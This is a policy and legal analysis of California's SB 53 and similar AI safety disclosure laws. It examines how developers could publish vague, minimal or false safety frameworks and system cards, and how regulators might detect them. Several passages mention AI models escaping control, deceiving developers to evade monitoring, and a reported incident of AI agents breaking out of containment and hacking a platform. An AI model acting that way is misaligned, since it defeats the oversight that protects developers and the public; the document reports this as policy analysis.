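# Empty and false safety statements under AI disclosure laws, and how regulators could detect them

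## What do AI safety disclosure laws require developers to publish?

AI safety disclosure laws require the developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, to follow what they publish, and not to mislead the public about the risk or how they manage it. Each developer decides most of what it publishes, which raises the questions of how far it can meet these duties with a statement that is vague, loosely interpreted or untrue, and how a regulator would find out.

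The main example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, few state bills addressed potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and SB 53 was the first of them to become law. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

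### From voluntary frameworks to a legal duty

AI companies began publishing safety policies before the law required them to. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the dangerous abilities the company would test for and the safeguards it would add if a model had them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for such abilities, had proposed the idea that year. In May 2024 sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting, to publish similar documents, now generally called frameworks. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to the updated edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for models in use. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection,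 and nine name conditions under which the company would hold back a release.

No AI law required companies to keep these promises or leave them unchanged. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. A new version is not necessarily weaker, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that the company can rewrite at will.

California's first attempt at a binding law, SB 1047, would have required much more than disclosure. The 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener would have made developers adopt safety protocols before training a model, install a way to shut it down, assess its risks and undergo outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee compliance, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Developers would have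 had to send their safety plans to the state Attorney General, who could have held them liable for harm, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, could give the public a false sense of security, and was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He still wanted safety protocols with enforceable consequences for companies that behaved badly.

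Newsom then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), was published on 17 June 2025. It proposed an approach called "trust but verify", without endorsing any particular bill. Developers know the most about their own models, the report argued, so the state should draw on that expertise and have them disclose what they know. Independent parties should then be able to check the developers' claims.

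Bommasani and colleagues drew on the history of tobacco to argue that transparency alone is insufficient, because a company can distort what the public understands even when good evidence exists. Tobacco companies had confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues did not accuse AI companies of the same motives. They also discussed "transparency washing", in which the pursuit of disclosure replaces real change. They recommended disclosure to the public at large, clear standards for it, and a concrete plan for using what companies disclose.

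Senator Wiener quickly took up the report. In July 2025, he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53, until then a smaller bill, would build on the "trust but verify" principle. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) noted that the final act adopted key elements of the report and would take effect on 1 January 2026.

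The legislature kept more of the provisions for trusting developers than of those for verifying what they say. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Late amendments dropped that requirement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The legislature also copied into SB 53's findings a sentence from the report's principles that names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as key instruments of transparency, but it left out the third-party evaluations.

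Observers disagree about how much verification SB 53 provides for. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, describes an approach that empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sees no systematic way to do so. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. ARI was arguing for a stricter federal law, but the statute supports it on this point, because SB 53 requires no audits or inspections. The law does give the Attorney General grounds to sue, and it protects certain employees who report violations.

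### Which developers and which risks

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

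Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report on each model and report serious incidents, and they may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so smaller ones do not face that penalty for breaking these rules.

"Catastrophic risk" also has a narrow meaning: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping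 the control of its developer or user. Risks from information that is already publicly accessible elsewhere do not count. The law would ordinarily not cover a developer's false description of how its chatbot affects teenagers' mental health, though another law might.

### The duties

SB 53 contains five separate duties that bear on what a developer publishes or reports.

| Duty | Who owes it | Who receives the information | When |
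|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Continuously, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | The public | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Large frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
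| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement | All frontier developers, about catastrophic risk and its management; large ones also about their framework | Any audience | Always |

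The central document under SB 53 is the framework, in which a developer describes how it "approaches" ten topics, ranging from capability thresholds to cybersecurity. The developer must write, implement, comply with and publish the framework. The duty to comply is the biggest change, because voluntary frameworks were only statements of intentions, whereas the state can enforce this one against the developer. The developer can still change the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

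The transparency report applies the framework to a particular model. A large developer must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments required by the framework, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took under the framework. Many developers already publish a system card, a long report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, with each release, and SB 53 lets them put the required information there. Smaller frontier developers need only give practical facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. In all these documents, a developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years.

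The public sees only part of what developers report. The Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries about models that a company uses internally and may not have released. These summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, so journalists and outside researchers would not be able to notice if a summary contained an invented test. An earlier draft of the law would have made the developers' assessments public.

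Incident reports are confidential too, and the threshold for them is high. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident, three require harm, such as a death or an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. When OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, the state said that the event did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The state can therefore lack a mandatory report to compare with the developer's public account of a serious event.

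As worded, the ban on false and misleading statements covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk anywhere, including in system cards, blog posts and interviews. For a large developer, it also covers statements about its framework. The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential reports but cannot sue for it, and neither can private parties.

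### Three kinds of failure

A developer can fall short under an AI safety disclosure law by publishing too little, by saying something untrue, or by not doing what its framework says. Each failure requires different evidence, and one of them may not be illegal.

A developer that leaves out a required topic has plainly not published a compliant framework. It is less clear whether a developer complies if it covers every topic but commits itself to almost nothing. As an extreme example, ARI argued that nothing in SB 53 prevents a company from stating that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A *minimal statement* is a true statement that covers the required headings but commits the developer to little or nothing. Because it is true, it does not violate the ban on false statements. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the bill in much the same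 way as ARI, but without the alarm. It said that developers must explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, and that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the explanation.

The most familiar failure is saying something untrue. A *fictitious statement* describes a test, safeguard or procedure that does not exist or that nobody carried out. For example, a system card might report that outside biologists spent two weeks testing whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, when no such test took place. Milder untrue statements include misreporting the score of a real test, or calling a filter robust after the developer's own staff have got past it.

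The remaining failure is not following the published framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a cybersecurity test before every release, then releases a model in March and tests it in April. The developer may have meant the promise when it published the framework, but SB 53 makes failing to comply with one's own framework a violation in itself, so the Attorney General does not have to show that anyone lied.

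The developer in this example would probably not admit to a breach. It might answer that "release", a word it chose and did not define, meant general release, and that in March only selected customers had the model. This is a *loose reading*, an interpretation of the developer's own commitment that lets it do less than the words appear to require. If the reading is fair, there is no breach; otherwise the developer has breached its framework, and it may also have made a false statement if its transparency report said that it had followed the framework.

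This gives a cautious company a reason to write vaguely. The more exactly a developer describes in its framework what it will do, and when, the easier it is for others to show that it did something else. A company that makes no commitments can't breach them, and it has little to lie about. Bommasani and colleagues expected that if developers disclosed their safety practices and someone independent verified them, competition would push the other way, in a "race to the top" among companies whose practices everyone could compare. But SB 53 requires only the disclosure.

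## How little can a developer publish and still comply?

A large frontier developer could probably satisfy SB 53's content rules with a framework of two or three pages. The framework must cover ten topics, but the law sets no minimum length, level of detail or safety standard for any of them. The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and it can choose the approach itself.

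### Ten topics without a minimum standard

The California Legislature set out the topics in section 22757.12(a) of the state's Business and Professions Code. The table lists them in order, with the main decisions each leaves to the developer.

| Topic | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| 1. National standards, international standards and agreed industry best practices | Which of them to build into the framework |
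| 2. Capability thresholds | How many to set, how high, and how to test for them |
| 3. Safeguards that respond to the test results | Which safeguards to use and how strong they must be |
| 4. Review of results and safeguards before a release or extensive internal use | Who reviews them and what would stop a release |
| 5. Assessment by third parties | Whom to involve and what they may see |
| 6. Updates to the framework | What triggers an update, and which changes to a model count as substantial |
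| 7. Security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Which thieves to defend against, and how |
| 8. Critical safety incidents | How to spot them and respond |
| 9. Internal governance | Who makes sure that staff follow the framework |
| 10. Catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | How to assess and manage it |

A few entries require specific content, though the developer still picks the criteria. Under topic 6, the developer must explain how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. Under topic 10, it must cover the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

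The legislature considered requiring more. The draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 would have required developers to describe their tests, safeguards and security "in specific detail", and to state how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. The final act contains neither requirement. That September, the committee listed "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the concessions to the bill's opponents.

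Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rated SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance. It scored three as "partial", five as "vague" and two as "absent", and concluded that the act provides only "disclosure of intentions". That conclusion is too harsh, because the state can penalise a developer that doesn't carry out its stated intentions. Some of the principles, such as the one on training data, also lie outside the act's purpose. But the conclusion fairly describes the act's ten topics, which by themselves don't require a developer to intend anything in particular.

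### Three answers on capability thresholds

Suppose that a developer is writing its entry on topic 2, and has three drafts.

A framework that covers the other nine topics but never mentions thresholds does not comply, because the developer must address "all of the following". The Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer does not publish a "compliant document", and would need no evidence beyond the framework itself.

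A bolder option than silence is to state, "We do not use capability thresholds." Topic 2 concerns thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so a developer without any could argue that it has nothing to describe. Topic 3 weakens this argument because it covers safeguards based on the results of the assessments in topic 2, so the legislature seems to have assumed that every large developer makes such assessments.

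The vague draft reads: "We assess risks where appropriate, using thresholds informed by expert judgement." It mentions the topic, but readers can't tell from it which abilities count as dangerous, who tests for them, or when.

The specific draft reads: "Before each release, we give the model 200 questions on handling dangerous viruses, written by outside virologists. If it scores higher than half of the virologists who took the same test, we do not release it until our safeguards have withstood two weeks of attack by an outside team." This plainly complies. It also gives the Attorney General a score, a condition and a time period to check. If the model scored above that threshold and the developer released it after only nine days of attack by the outside team, the developer broke its own framework.

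A specific threshold can still be too lenient. The developer could replace "half of the virologists" with "all of the virologists" and still comply. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company can define a threshold clearly and still set it too high to catch a dangerous ability before release. The Attorney General could not object under any of the ten topics, because none of them sets an acceptable level of risk.

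### Does "where appropriate" describe an approach?

Only the vague draft is hard to judge. Its defenders would start with the word "approaches" and argue that a company that decides case by case has described its approach truthfully. They would add that the legislature removed the words "in specific detail", which suggests that it did not want to require such detail. The act also uses similar language when it requires developers to review their frameworks every year and update them "as appropriate". And a company facing a civil penalty could fairly complain that no provision specified how much detail was enough.

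The Attorney General would start with the definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A protocol sets out what staff should do. The phrase "where appropriate" gives them nothing to carry out, and if such wording were enough, the duties to implement the framework and comply with it would require nothing. The penalty clause supports this reading, because the word "compliant" implies that a developer can publish a document that doesn't meet the law's requirements.

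The act also directs courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". The legislature stated those purposes in its findings, where it said that some developers' voluntary reports were not "consistent and sufficient" and that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". A sentence that would be equally true of almost any company is hard to call objective.

The committee's remark that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk is weak evidence that the final act tolerates vagueness. The remark had already appeared in the committee's analysis of the July draft, which still contained the words "in specific detail", so the committee evidently saw no conflict between demanding detail and letting developers choose their own standard of safety. The later deletion of those words is better evidence that the act tolerates vagueness.

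On balance, the Attorney General has the stronger argument against the bare sentence. The same reasoning applies to ARI's extreme example of a company that admits to doing "essentially nothing", because a document with no protocols does not fit the definition of a framework.

The reasoning works much less well against a slightly fuller answer, such as this: "Our safety team tests each new model for dangerous biological and cyber abilities before release. It compares the results with thresholds that it sets with outside experts, and reports to the chief executive, who decides." This describes a protocol, with a team, a sequence and a decision-maker, but it does not reveal where the thresholds lie, what the tests are, or whether the chief executive has to consider the results. A court would probably accept it, since the act does not require numbers. A reasonable guess at the legal minimum is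 ten paragraphs like this.

How little a developer can publish and still comply is still a guess. Ziosi and colleagues, writing in November 2026, listed the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes in implementing the law. But the law gives no agency the power to issue binding rules on the subject. Unless the legislature addresses the question, the answer will have to come from informal guidance, the Attorney General's choice of cases, and the courts.

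### Summaries, redactions and amendments

The transparency report could in principle make up for a thin framework. The July draft would have required developers to publish the results of their risk assessments, the time and access that outside testers had, and any limits on what those testers could disclose. If a release posed a catastrophic risk, the developer would also have had to publish its reasons for going ahead. The final act requires only summaries, and a developer could fully meet the requirement on outside evaluators' involvement by stating that they took no part.

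A vague framework also makes the summary empty. When a summary says "the model did not reach our threshold", readers who can look up the published virology threshold know that the model scored no higher than half of the experts, but if the threshold is a matter of unspecified expert judgement, they learn only that the company was satisfied.

Because the developer may put these summaries anywhere in a system card, readers may have to search for them. The act also sets no template, despite the finding about "standardized" reporting, so two companies can report similar tests in ways that nobody can compare.

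Developers can also redact details from the documents. They decide which trade secrets and security-sensitive details it is "necessary" to remove, and no official has to approve the redactions before publication. Some redactions are sensible, since publishing the 200 virology questions, for example, might help someone grow a virus. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would do better to write vaguely than to write precisely and redact, because redactions are visible and the full text stays on file.

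Finally, a developer can change its framework at any time without permission. Suppose the developer with the specific draft learns that its next model outscores most of the virologists. It replaces the test with "a material increase in risk, in the judgement of our experts" and releases the model a week later. Three weeks after that, it publishes the new framework, with the justification that the old test no longer reflected real-world danger. The rule on amendments seems to allow this, because the developer has 30 days to publish a material change and the act sets no standard for a good justification. The Attorney General could argue that the developer must comply with the framework it has published, so the old version was still binding on the day of the release, but it is unclear from the text which of them is right.

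Companies loosened their frameworks in similar ways before the law took effect. Stelling and colleagues compared successive 2025 versions of two companies' frameworks. In February, xAI, which makes the Grok models, promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August it wrote that "we may notify" them. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. Its next version referred only to "historical rates". Neither company gave a clear justification for the changes.

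Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally from the February 2026 version of its policy. SB 53 now requires every large developer to give some explanation when it weakens such a promise, but does not stop it from doing so.

### What the published frameworks contain

The most detailed study of what companies promise is again by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit. They assessed twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving "we may" less credit than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

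The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The scores are low partly because the study judged the frameworks against practices that older industries had decades to develop. The study measured whether companies make commitments, not whether those commitments are any good. SaferAI had also helped write the third-place framework, from the Emirati company G42.

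Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% on how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model, but none reached 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk the company would accept. The companies instead used words such as "severe" and "acceptable". A reader can often find out who will make the decision, but not which result would lead them to reject the model.

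Some of these omissions have an innocent explanation. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the field lacks clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk and for linking a model's abilities to them. Without such methods, a company can't publish well-founded numbers. But this doesn't explain more routine omissions, such as failing to say how often the company will run its tests. Anthropic received full marks on that criterion, while seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

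The study covers versions from 2025, before SB 53 was in force. For 2026, the best comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, four of them about safety frameworks, with evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts did the grading, though not every expert graded every subject. Four of the companies, DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, had published no framework. The table shows the other five, with their safety framework grades from the previous edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), and their scores from SaferAI.

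| Company | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 versions | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

SB 53 took effect between the two editions. Two grades rose, two fell and one stayed the same. Data on five companies over half a year is too limited to measure the law's effect, and the experts weighed the indicators as they saw fit, so a small change in a grade may mean little. The Future of Life Institute found that the five companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that thresholds were still rarely quantitative. The law may so far have made the documents longer without making them much more exact.

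None of these grades means that a company broke the law, because the experts received SB 53's requirements as background and did not grade against them. A company can also have one document for legal compliance and another for its wider ambitions. Anthropic, for example, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues scored its older Responsible Scaling Policy because the policy was more comprehensive.

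Disclosure outside the frameworks is also patchy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which range from training data to the effects of a model after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Changes to the indicators and the mix of companies may account for part of the fall, but some companies had also stopped publishing facts they used to disclose. The index shows how much companies publish when they have a choice, but it is a poor measure of compliance with SB 53 because it covers far more than catastrophic risk.

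### The incentive to be vague

Even honest companies have an incentive to write vaguely. A company whose framework contains fifty dated commitments could break the law by missing any one of them because a test ran late or it was short of staff. A company with a vague framework mainly risks a dispute over whether it is detailed enough. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, but reply that frameworks are supposed to create this kind of accountability. That is a good reason for the public to want detail, but it gives companies little incentive to provide it.

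The freedom to amend lets developers escape their commitments, but it also reduces the problem by making commitments less risky to write down. A company that finds a promise unworkable can withdraw it before breaking it, if it notices in time and is willing to explain why.

A company can also promise to measure something without committing to act on the result, which makes the promise easy to keep. According to METR, xAI relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other companies. Yet the Future of Life Institute called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding", because no procedure links a breach of them to the decision to release a model.

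Some people expect developers to publish detailed statements even if the law doesn't require them, because detail would improve their place in public comparisons, earn customers' trust, and keep them in line with what rivals already do.

There is some evidence for the first. When the transparency index asked companies in 2024 to submit reports on themselves, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, according to Wan and colleagues. Bad results can also bring bad publicity. The July safety index led to an Axios story headlined *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But the pressure seems to work mainly on companies near the bottom of the rankings. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the 2025 transparency index, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a low rank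 but gain little from a high one. A company with that goal would publish about as much as its rivals, but no more.

Customers may reward detail more strongly. The three most open companies in the same index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78 points. All three sell mainly to other businesses, which have a clear interest in knowing what they are buying. None of them, however, is among the five companies that Stelling and colleagues class as leading in model capabilities. Amazon also focuses on business customers, but it ranked no higher than the middle of the index.

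Developers will find it harder to claim that detail is impossible when their rivals provide it. A company that combined the best provision any of the twelve companies had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. SB 53 provides a limited legal basis for this comparison, because topic 1 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". Once most companies adopt a practice, it becomes awkward for the rest to leave it out.

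But companies can also copy each other in weakening their commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also allows it to consider how much risk a release would add to the risk competitors' models already pose. Clauses like these let a company relax its commitments to match its least careful rival's without breaking its own framework.

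## When is a safety statement false or misleading?

A developer that publishes more than the minimum risks publishing something wrong. SB 53 prohibits statements that are "materially false or misleading", but it doesn't penalise every error. The law doesn't define those words, so a court would have to take their meaning from older law.

### Two bans and one penalty

Section 22757.12(e)(1) of the California Business and Professions Code prohibits two kinds of materially false or misleading statements. A frontier developer of any size may not make such statements about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make them about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework.

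The bans overlap a good deal. A framework is by definition a set of protocols for dealing with catastrophic risk, so a large developer that falsely claims to have followed its framework has usually also misdescribed how it manages that risk. The second ban mainly prevents quibbles over whether a statement concerns catastrophic risk. For example, a company that falsely announced it had appointed the compliance officer its framework calls for might argue that the announcement concerned staffing, but that argument would not help it under the second ban.

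The first ban covers only statements about the developer's own frontier models, so a chief executive who declares that AI could never help anyone build a biological weapon could claim to have been talking about AI in general. Neither ban contains a word such as "knowingly", so the developer's state of mind matters mainly through the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. According to the California Assembly's privacy committee, legislators added this exception to narrow the prohibition.

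The first ban also applies to smaller developers, but they face no fine for breaking it. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only a large frontier developer has to pay for a prohibited statement, and the law firm Mayer Brown reads the act the same way in *California Enacts SB-53* (2025).

That duty still has some force. A small developer, like a large one, may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a false statement to the Attorney General. SB 53 also leaves other laws in place, including the Unfair Competition Law, which four organisations invoked against five AI companies in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). A successful developer will not stay small for long, and a start-up owned by a technology giant is large from the outset because its affiliates' revenue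 counts.

### Falsity, opinion and puffery

Suppose a developer gives its model 100 hacking tasks. The model solves 10 of them with one attempt at each, and 40 with several. The table uses this test to illustrate the main legal terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A statement that does not match the facts | "The model solved none of the tasks." |
| Misleading half-truth | A literally true statement that gives readers a wrong impression because of what it leaves out | "The model solved 10 of the tasks." |
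| Omission | A fact that the developer leaves out | The developer never mentions the test. |
| Material | Important enough to affect the judgement of the people for whom the statement is meant | Reporting 10 instead of 40 is material; reporting 39 is not. |
| Opinion | A judgement that the speaker presents as uncertain | "We believe the model adds little to what skilled hackers can already do." |
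| Puffery | Praise too vague for anyone to check or rely on | "We set the standard for responsible AI." |

Materiality depends on the reader. In securities law, where courts have developed the idea furthest, the reader is a reasonable investor. SB 53 has no obvious equivalent, but the legislature wrote in its findings that reporting should give accurate information to "the government and the public", so a court would probably consider what matters to a reasonable official or citizen. The act also requires companies to summarise certain information in their transparency reports, which suggests that this information is important. A company that misstated any of it, such as a test result, would struggle to argue that the misstatement was immaterial.

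An omission alone does not violate either ban, since both require a statement. An omission is relevant to the bans when it turns something the developer did say into a half-truth. Leaving a required summary out of a transparency report is also illegal, but the violation is failing to publish a compliant document.

This gives companies an incentive to keep quiet. One objection raised in a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on the web forum LessWrong was that companies would avoid talking about catastrophic risk in interviews and posts, because silence is safer than a statement that might prove false. Large developers must address the subject in their frameworks and transparency reports, but they can stay silent everywhere else. Companies have made a similar argument against securities law, and the usual reply is that sellers have strong commercial reasons to talk about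 their products. That reply is weaker here, because few companies increase their sales by discussing the catastrophic risks of their products.

### What an opinion implies

Many safety claims are judgements about what a model might do, so regulators need to know when an opinion can be false or misleading. The best guide is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare provided pharmacy services to nursing-home residents. In a document it had to file before selling shares, it said it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers and others were lawful. The federal government later sued Omnicare for allegedly taking kickbacks from manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, arguing that Omnicare's statements of belief were wrong, though they did not dispute that it had made them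 sincerely.

The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. If the coffee is cold, "the coffee is hot" is false, but "I think the coffee is hot" is true as long as the speaker believes it. An opinion statement can still be false if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion, or if the statement includes a false fact. As an example of the second, the Court imagined a chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions have the sharpest picture because they use a patented technology unavailable to competitors. If the company has no such technology, her statement is false even if she sincerely believes the picture is the sharpest.

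The Court's most useful point for AI safety is that a sincere opinion can still mislead readers about its basis. When a company writes in a formal filing that it believes its conduct is lawful, investors assume it made a meaningful legal inquiry. If the company never consulted a lawyer, or its lawyers advised the opposite, it has misled investors.

The Court also said that a company need not mention every fact that weighs against its opinion. If one junior lawyer had doubts and six senior colleagues approved, for example, the company can leave out the junior lawyer's doubts. Readers must take account of hedges, disclaimers and the customs of the industry. A plaintiff also has to identify particular facts about what the company knew or failed to investigate, which the Court called "no small task for an investor". The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether the pension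 funds had done so.

No court appears to have applied these tests to SB 53 as of early December 2026. Ziosi and colleagues were still writing in November about choices California would make "at the beginning of implementation". On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its safety assurances (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026), but the title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

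*Omnicare*, a federal ruling about share sales, does not bind a California court interpreting a state AI law. It concerned Section 11 of the Securities Act, which makes companies liable for untrue filings even if they did not mean to deceive. It is disputed whether the ruling's tests suit Section 10 of the Securities Exchange Act, which targets fraud. The title of Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* refers to the poor fit.

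A California court still has a good reason to borrow the tests. The U.S. Supreme Court found the same principles in the general law of misrepresentation, which is older than the securities laws and applies especially strongly when the speaker has special knowledge that the audience lacks. An AI developer has such knowledge when it describes its own unreleased model.

SB 53's wording could make it stricter than Section 11. Section 11 prohibits an untrue statement "of a material fact", and the Court remarked that without those last words the ban would have included opinions. SB 53's bans apply to a false "statement", with no mention of fact, so the Attorney General could argue that a mistaken opinion about catastrophic risk is itself false. A developer would answer with the good-faith exception, which protects honest and reasonable opinions, so the argument would matter mostly for sincere but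 careless opinions.

### Five statements about one test

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that, before each release, outside biologists will spend two weeks testing whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen. The developer is now writing the system card for a new model.

Suppose a developer writes, "Outside biologists tested the model for two weeks and found that it gave novices no significant help," but nobody ran the test. The Attorney General would have to prove that the test did not happen. Two weeks of work by outsiders normally creates records, such as a contract, invoices, logs of access to the model and a report. If the developer could produce none of them, a court could infer that there was no test.

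The precise wording would also help the state, which would have a very strong case once the facts were known. If the developer replied that two of its employees had tried some questions one afternoon, the statement would still be false about who did the testing and for how long. The state could easily show materiality, because the statement covers an assessment, its result and the involvement of outsiders, all of which the act requires the developer to summarise.

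A developer says, "We tested the model for two weeks before release." Biologists did run the tests, but on a version from six weeks earlier, which the developer then trained further. The statement is either false or only a half-truth, depending on what "the model" means. The Attorney General would have to prove which version the biologists tested, that readers would take the statement to mean the released version, and that the difference was material.

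The last point would probably decide the case. The case is strong if the later training consisted of thousands of biology problems, because the old result is then weak evidence about the released model, but not if the training only made the model more polite. The developer's own framework may help settle this, because a company could hardly call two versions the same model if the changes between them met its own criteria for a substantial modification.

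The developer might also argue that companies commonly test a nearly finished version, and that informed readers know this. That defence would be stronger if the reasonable reader were a specialist rather than an ordinary citizen, and the act does not specify which. The developer could have avoided the dispute by adding the words "an earlier version of".

Suppose a developer writes in its system card, "We believe the risk that the model will help a novice make a pathogen is low," but leaves out that biologists had reported novices completing twice as many steps with the model as without it. The Attorney General could try to prove that the people responsible for the statement did not believe it, but that would be hard without evidence such as a message in which one of them called the risk high.

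It is easier to argue that the sentence misled readers about its basis. Someone who reads "we believe the risk is low" in a system card will assume that the belief fairly reflects the company's own test results. Here the main test suggested otherwise, much as if Omnicare had said it believed its contracts were legal after its lawyers had advised that they were not. The case would be far weaker if six of the biologists had found no danger and one had disagreed. Even then, a simple count could mislead a court if only the dissenter had tested the finished model.

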